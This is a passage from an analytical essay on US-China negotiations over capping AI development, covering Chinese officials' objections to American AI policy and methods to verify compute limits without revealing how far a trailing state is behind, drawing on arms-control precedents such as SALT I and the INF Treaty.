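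Bessent announced the understanding on military decisions that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account mentioned human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. The two governments scheduled the next AI dialogue for 27 November, again as part of the trade talks, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

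China has agreed to talk, exchange warnings and endorse human control. It hasn't had to decide on a cap with inspections, because Washington hasn't offered one. For now, the state openly refusing limits is the leading one, the United States. At the November summit in Shenzhen, Trump told leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026).

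### What Chinese officials object to

When Chinese officials object to American AI policy, they complain about exclusion and containment. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative says that all countries, whatever their size or strength, have an equal right to develop AI. In July 2026 Xi warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran.

In September 2026 China's Foreign Ministry rejected calls by American AI companies to slow development and warned against spreading panic, according to an Axios report cited in 观察者网's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026). Chinese officials may have expected a slowdown to bind China too, since the companies' leaders had also called for the two countries to coordinate their safety standards. That could explain why China rejected the calls even if it mainly wants to slow the leading state.

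Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning again objected to exclusion on 16 November, saying that nobody should form closed, exclusive circles in AI, after the United States had signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries (曾, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, 2026). Another spokesman, Guo Jiakun, had said in September that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI (俄罗斯卫星通讯社, *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制*, 2026). At the United Nations, China would have more allies against an American proposal than it has in talks with the United States alone.

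On 1 December China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of trying to suppress Chinese AI by restricting advanced chips and remote access to computing power abroad, according to a report from Hong Kong (蕭, *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑*). The accusation came less than two weeks after the friendly meeting in Shenzhen. China would probably judge an American cap by whether these restrictions stayed in place.

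None of these Chinese statements gives fear of exposing weakness in AI as a reason to refuse limits. That motive is an inference from what Chinese officers and scholars have written about nuclear weapons and military transparency. The closest official statement is the 2025 white paper's principle that each country should decide voluntarily what to disclose, but the government applies this principle to arms control in general.

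A government that feared exposure might not say so, since admitting the fear would suggest weakness. But Chinese officers and scholars have explained for years that military openness endangers the weaker side. If they had the same worry about AI, some of them would probably have written about it.

Chinese AI developers have also been frank about their shortage of chips. According to Remler, some have said they may never catch their American competitors. They may be hoping for more money or chips from their own government, and they don't speak for the army. Still, a state determined to hide its weakness in AI could have told them to stop.

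China may even gain from looking weak. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing claims to be behind and wins concessions, citing its entry into the World Trade Organization and its talks with the Obama administration on cybersecurity. The Kyoto Protocol also fits this pattern. A country that proves it is behind can claim more room to grow in trade and climate talks, but in a contest for military advantage, the same proof may tempt its rival to demand more. China's view of inspections could therefore depend on which kind of negotiation it thinks it is in.

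If China exaggerates its weakness to win concessions, it would not want inspectors, because they might find it stronger than it claims. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the newspaper that some Americans wonder whether China's focus on practical applications is a "fake out" for a secret programme. If it is, China's motive for refusing inspections would be to hide a strength, the opposite of the motive in the argument about exposure.

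Domestic secrecy is harder to find in official statements because governments don't announce it as a reason to refuse inspections. War on the Rocks observes that China sees the security risks of AI partly as risks to the regime and the Communist Party. A data centre may run censorship or surveillance systems as well as train new models, so an inspector checking its activity could learn things the Party wants to keep private. China would have this reason to refuse Plan A's auditors even if it were ahead in AI.

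### Kimmel's survey of negotiators

The survey by Kimmel, the former diplomat, gives some idea of what the two governments could agree on despite their distrust. Kimmel polled veterans of official talks under Obama, Trump and Biden, and a second group who work on AI safety in unofficial dialogues between experts. Each expert rated 12 topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility, meaning the chance of meaningful progress, and again for value in reducing serious risks. The veterans of official talks gave only two of the topics better than even odds.

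Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation was valuable. The experts from the unofficial dialogues were more optimistic about almost every topic and saw the topics as more urgent. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, the leading topics were:

- the risk that AI helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from terrorists and other non-state actors
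- nuclear risk

Two governments can start on all of these without showing each other how strong they are in AI, but also without accepting a limit on their AI, so the ranking fits lock-in and containment as well as exposure. Kimmel asked which topics could make progress, and we can't tell from the ratings why the others might fail. He also doesn't report how many experts answered, so small differences between topics may mean little.

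His own explanation of China's reluctance combines several motives. He thinks China may see proposals such as Plan A as a covert way to contain its rise, and he says it is hesitant to offer the transparency that arms control needs. He also reports the view of American hawks that China drags out negotiations to delay changes to the status quo. A state that expected to catch up would have good reason to stall.

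China has also broken off talks over unrelated disputes, so a future refusal to discuss a cap might have nothing to do with AI. After Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended talks on military affairs, law enforcement and climate change. During the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023, the Chinese military didn't take a call from the American defence secretary on a line set up for crises.

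### A few months behind or several years

The weight of each motive depends on the size of the gap. A state that is a few months behind would soon reach a cap set at the leading state's level, so it would gain equality while giving up little. It also has little to fear from exposure, since outsiders can already estimate a gap of that size to within several months. In the racing example, showing the leading state that its rival was only seven months behind helped to preserve the cap.

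A trailing state's main reason to refuse a cap is that it may soon do better, and a freeze would take away that chance. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel discussion that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates cooperation.

A state that is years behind has less hope of catching up and more to gain from slowing the leader. Lock-in should trouble it less, because without a cap it might fall even further behind. Exposure matters more, but only if the leader thinks the gap is smaller than it is. A state that is far behind and overestimated wants the cap most and has the most to lose from inspection, so the argument about exposure applies to it better than to a close runner-up.

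States with no prospect of competing may accept both an inferior position and inspections. More than 180 countries have done so under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons while the others promise not to acquire them and accept inspections of their nuclear material. Many had never wanted nuclear weapons, or had an ally that possessed them. India, which could build its own, refused to join and called the treaty discriminatory. Most countries without advanced AI might respond to a cap as the treaty's non-nuclear members did, particularly if it gave them access to the technology's civilian uses.

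China is months behind in AI models but further behind in chips. Bessent said in November that Chinese chipmaking was "probably many years behind", according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. An inspection that counted chips would therefore reveal a larger gap than tests of China's released models would. But if other American officials share Bessent's opinion, an accurate count might well raise their estimate of China's strength.

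## Ways to show compliance without showing the size of the gap

If a trailing state won't sign because it fears exposure, negotiators can look for a way to verify that it is below the cap without revealing how far below. The United States and the Soviet Union twice reached agreement after a dispute over inspectors, each time by a different route.

### What SALT I and the INF Treaty kept hidden

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences at their existing levels, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused. Coe and Vaynman find that American officials privately disliked the inspections too, because Soviet inspectors might learn about American warheads and how the warheads got past defences.

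By 1972, when the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) succeeded, satellites had made inspectors unnecessary. Satellites could reliably find silos and submarines but couldn't count the missiles, so the negotiators limited launchers instead. An AI treaty could do the same by capping something visible from space, such as the number of very large data centres.

Satellites weren't enough to verify the INF Treaty of 1987, because it covered mobile missiles, which crews could move at night. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". Critics called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast-cereal factory, and the CIA suggested dropping on-site inspection altogether. The final treaty let each side visit specified sites and keep permanent monitors at the gate of one missile factory.

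The Soviet factory made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. Its first stage matched that of the banned SS-20, so the two missiles looked alike from outside. American engineers designed a scanner, similar to an X-ray machine, for the factory exit. It measured the second stage through the closed canister, so inspectors could tell whether a missile was banned without seeing the rest of its design. Soviet officials watched the scanner closely and later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than agreed.

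The scanner protected the missile's design, but a state that trails in AI worries more about revealing its numbers. Inspectors at the gate could still count the missiles that came out, and both sides had to declare every banned missile before destroying it. The Soviet Union could accept this count easily because it had more than twice as many of these missiles as the United States.

In separate talks on conventional forces, Soviet leaders did face having a weakness exposed. In August 1986 Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the general staff, warned the Politburo that inspectors would find weak and disorganized Soviet divisions in Europe and "see all that shame". The political leaders overruled him. They had no device to hide the disorder, and decided they could tolerate foreigners seeing it.

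### A yes-or-no answer

Someone both sides trust could take the state's chip numbers and activity records, do the arithmetic and announce only whether the state is under the ceiling.

How much the rival learns from a yes, meaning that the state is under the cap, depends on where the cap is. In the earlier case, analysts think the trailing state has between one and three million H100-equivalents. If the cap is five million, a yes adds nothing to what they know. If the cap is two million, a yes rules out the upper half of their range. If the cap is later lowered to 1.5 million, another yes would narrow the range again, so a cap that the parties keep lowering reveals more than a fixed one.

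Cryptography could replace the trusted person. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which applies the method to the training of language models, specifies that the auditor learns nothing except that the statement is true. For a cap on chips, it might work like this:

1. The state lists all its chips in a register and gives its rival a hash of the register. A hash is a short code that nobody can turn back into the original, and that would no longer match if the state changed an entry.
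2. The state's computers produce a proof that the register behind the hash lists no more than five million chips.
3. The rival checks the proof without seeing the register.

A careless design could still reveal how many chips the state has. If the state sent a separate hash for each chip, its rival could count the hashes.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) describes a similar system for nuclear weapons. Each warhead has a sealed record that grows whenever someone moves, inspects or dismantles it, and a proof shows that each change follows the treaty's rules. The system combines American and Russian hash standards and stays secure as long as either one does. Its developers showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

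The proof is reliable only if the register is accurate. Perry argues that governments keep accurate warhead databases because losing track of a warhead is dangerous, and because satellites and spies might expose a false database. A government would run much less risk by keeping a second, secret list of chips than by keeping one of warheads.

It is also much harder to prove what the chips have been doing than to prove how many are listed in a register. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proving how a developer trained a model is far harder than proving that a finished model gave a particular answer, because training takes a long time and often involves randomness. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares some alternatives. Secure areas inside chips are fast, but users have to trust the manufacturer, which would be awkward for China if the manufacturer were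 American. Replaying parts of the training takes little computation but gives only statistical assurance.

### Devices in the data centre

Engineers can write code that keeps only the result of an inspection, which a human inspector cannot do. Lawfare points out that both sides can read the code before it runs, and cites a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. This gives the host some of the demonstrable control that Vaynman wants for monitoring equipment.

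*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a whole data centre. A device on every cable to the outside world hashes all the traffic. The rival receives the hashes, while the operator keeps the original data. Later the rival picks some hashes at random, and the operator must submit the matching data to a secure computer, which checks it without showing it to the rival. With 3,200 random checks, the rival has a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports one record in a thousand.

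Optical splitters let the operator see everything the device sends to the rival, so neither side has to trust the other's processors. But someone must guard the building to make sure no cable bypasses the device, and guards can see how big the building is. The device also doesn't prevent a forbidden training run, but only makes it hard to get the results out of the building.

Another proposal, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), would put a tamper-proof enclosure and a small processor on AI chips. The processor could certify that a training run stayed under a limit, or stop it at the limit. According to the proposal, early versions might have to compromise on security. If the rival insisted on examining every enclosure, it would also learn how many chips the state had.

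Simpler sensors reveal less but are easier to fool. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the power use of Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden computation equal to 116% of the declared capacity. Under the most restrictive conditions, in which monitors could also rerun the declared work, the amount that could not be ruled out fell to 5.9%.

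Monitors could instead restrict the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions need to exchange much less. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI chips that confirm such limits can separate the two activities. Monitors wouldn't need to see any code, but they would need access to the chips, so they could count them.

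Most of this equipment was still experimental in late 2026. Cankaya and colleagues had published a specification and expected that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The engineering firm Amodo was building a pilot with network taps on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. A treaty would have to cover data centres with 100,000 chips or more, whose owners might be trying to cheat.

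### A third party that keeps the figures

An international body could collect the sensitive figures and tell the trailing state's rivals only whether the state complies. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, proposes an organization that would combine features of the chemical weapons inspectorate and the network that monitors for nuclear tests. It would gather data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, and send inspectors if something looked wrong.

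Unusual computing activity would trigger an inspection automatically. AMC Insights argues that governments have been unwilling to demand inspections of a violator backed by a great power, so the system shouldn't depend on one state accusing another.

The trailing state's figures could still reach its rival. Inspectors might pass them on, as there were spies among the UN inspectors in Iraq. The governing board could also leak them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has a board of 35 countries and reserves 13 seats for those with advanced nuclear technology, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). On a similar board for AI, officials from the leading state would receive the inspectors' reports. The trailing state would therefore have to insist that the reports leave out its totals, and no body with such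 rules exists for AI.

### Relying on what rivals can already see

The trailing state gives away nothing new if its rival relies on satellites, trade records and spies, but the rival then has to accept what those sources miss. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that small sites are hard to spot from above because a site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

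The trailing state could help its rival check compliance without admitting inspectors. It could promise not to interfere with satellites, as the START nuclear treaties required, and it could share electricity records, which Scher and colleagues consider less sensitive than most intelligence. But if its grid had much less spare power for data centres than its rival assumed, the records might reveal that.

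### Proving that no chips are missing

Checks on declared chips can't detect chips that a state hasn't declared. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that the value of such checks depends on how much of the total stock they cover. A state well below the cap can easily prove that its declared sites comply, but to prove that it has no other sites, it must allow a wide search or a full count.

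A search would have to cover thousands of buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that are big enough to hold 100 H100s, and many other commercial buildings use as much electricity. Auditors doing a full count would follow every chip from the factory or the border to where it is now. They could then be sure that few were missing, but they would also learn the total.

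The rival's need for either depends on how close the state could be to the cap. Suppose the cap is five million H100-equivalents per country. The trailing state has one million and declares them all, but its rival suspects it may be hiding another two million. Both the real stock and the suspected one then double every year.

| | Declared chips | Suspected hidden chips | Hidden chips needed to break the cap |
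|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 million | 2 million | 4 million |
| After one year | 2 million | 4 million | 3 million |
| After two years | 4 million | 8 million | 1 million |

At first the rival doesn't need to look for hidden chips, because even if its worst suspicion were right, the state would have three million chips, well under the cap. The state could therefore keep its declaration sealed or make none. After one year the worst case is six million, and the rival would want to rule out at least a million of the suspected chips. After two years it would want to rule out seven million.

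By then a full count would do the state less harm, because it would show that the state had four-fifths of the permitted maximum. A state whose growth had stalled would be worse off. If it still had only one million chips after a year, but its rival thought it might have six million, the rival would demand a count, which would expose the weakness the state wanted to hide.

A ceiling on single training runs allows less secrecy, because even a country with few chips may have enough for one forbidden run. Under the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could finish such a run in just over two days. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the ceiling at 10²⁷ FLOP. A run that size would take the same site more than six years, or under eight months with 100,000 chips, which would be hard but perhaps not impossible to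 hide. If better algorithms forced negotiators to lower the ceiling, small hidden sites could matter even if the trailing state never caught up.

Sampling could let a state show compliance while revealing less about how far behind it is. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could check samples of sales records instead of reading all of them. If inspectors picked 300 chips at random from a complete record and found every one at a declared site, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% were missing, without needing to know the total number of chips.

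But 1% of three million is 30,000 chips, enough to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a day. Smuggled chips wouldn't appear in the records. For chips made domestically, the inspectors would have to know that the factory's records were complete, and checking the factory's output could reveal the total anyway. Sampling is therefore more useful for a cap on the national stock, where 30,000 chips hardly matter, than for a low ceiling on training runs.

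### Disclosing in stages

When a state can't avoid disclosing its total, it can try to delay the disclosure. The 1959 Soviet disarmament proposal tied the amount of inspection to the two sides' progress in disarming, so that each would reveal its most sensitive secrets only after the other had become less dangerous. The CIA's 1951 report also proposed reserving some information for later phases.

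Sealed declarations would make it easier for a state to show compliance without showing how far behind it is. Perry describes a proposal from a 2005 National Academies report in which each side hands over a hashed declaration of its whole stockpile and reveals the contents piece by piece. Neither side can revise the parts that are still sealed, and as the opened parts prove accurate, each gains confidence in the rest of the other's declaration.

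A trailing state in AI might seal its chip register when it signs an agreement, then open a section each time the leading state lifts an export control or closes a large training site. The figures would become less useful with time. If the state doubled its stock every year and revealed the original total after three years, it would have eight times as many chips by then. However, the leading state would have to make its early concessions before it knew whether the register was complete, so it would probably agree only to small ones.

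### Paying for exposure

The leading state could also compensate its rival for the risk. Wasil and colleagues find that the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate attract members by helping them use nuclear technology and chemistry for peaceful purposes. An AI agreement could similarly offer chips, access to advanced models or a promise of military protection.

Paying the monitored side more doesn't help if a deal fails Coe and Vaynman's security requirement, because it leaves the monitoring side with even less from the deal and makes attacking more tempting.

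Unlike money, chips would reduce the weakness that inspectors would expose. In the earlier example, racing made sense for the leading state only if its rival was at least 12 months behind. If an inspection revealed a gap of 14 months, giving the trailing state enough chips to cut the gap to 11 would make racing a mistake again. But the leading state would have to hand over the chips before it saw the inspection results, and its export controls exist to prevent such transfers.

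Chips may also come with more monitoring. One plan in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) would have cloud companies report twice a year to the US Commerce Department or accredited auditors on how much computing each customer had used. If a trailing state accepted chips on these terms in return for allowing inspections, the reports would reveal still more about its computing.

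A rival can also easily take back some of what it gives in return for inspections. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions, although IAEA reports showed that Iran was still complying at the time. Iran lost the relief, but other governments still knew what the inspectors had learned. A trailing state should therefore prefer owning chips that can't be disabled remotely to having a licence or cloud account that its rival could cancel.

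### A promise that nobody can enforce

The leading state could promise not to exploit what it learns, but nobody could enforce that promise or even tell whether the state was keeping it. If Washington tightened its controls on memory chips a month after inspectors found a shortage of them in China, it could say it had planned to do so all along.

The leading state's promise needn't be enforceable if that state does better by keeping the agreement than by breaking it. Coe and Vaynman use this as their test of a safe deal. The INF Treaty seems to have met it, since by 1987 both governments valued the treaty more than anything they might gain from what their inspectors saw. Negotiators can help by limiting what inspectors see and by spreading the benefits over many years, so that the leading state would always lose something by breaking the agreement.

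This answers the fear of an attack or an open race well, because the trailing state would notice either one and could punish it by expelling the inspectors and ending its own restraint. That threat is weaker if the inspectors have found that the state is too far behind for its restraint to matter much.

The reply is less convincing for export controls and hard bargaining, where the leading state can use what it learns without visibly violating any agreement. The trailing state can protect itself a little by settling the terms before the first inspection. In the earlier bargaining example, a weak rival would have saved 4 by signing before it was inspected. But when the agreement came up for renewal, the leading state would know how much more it could demand.
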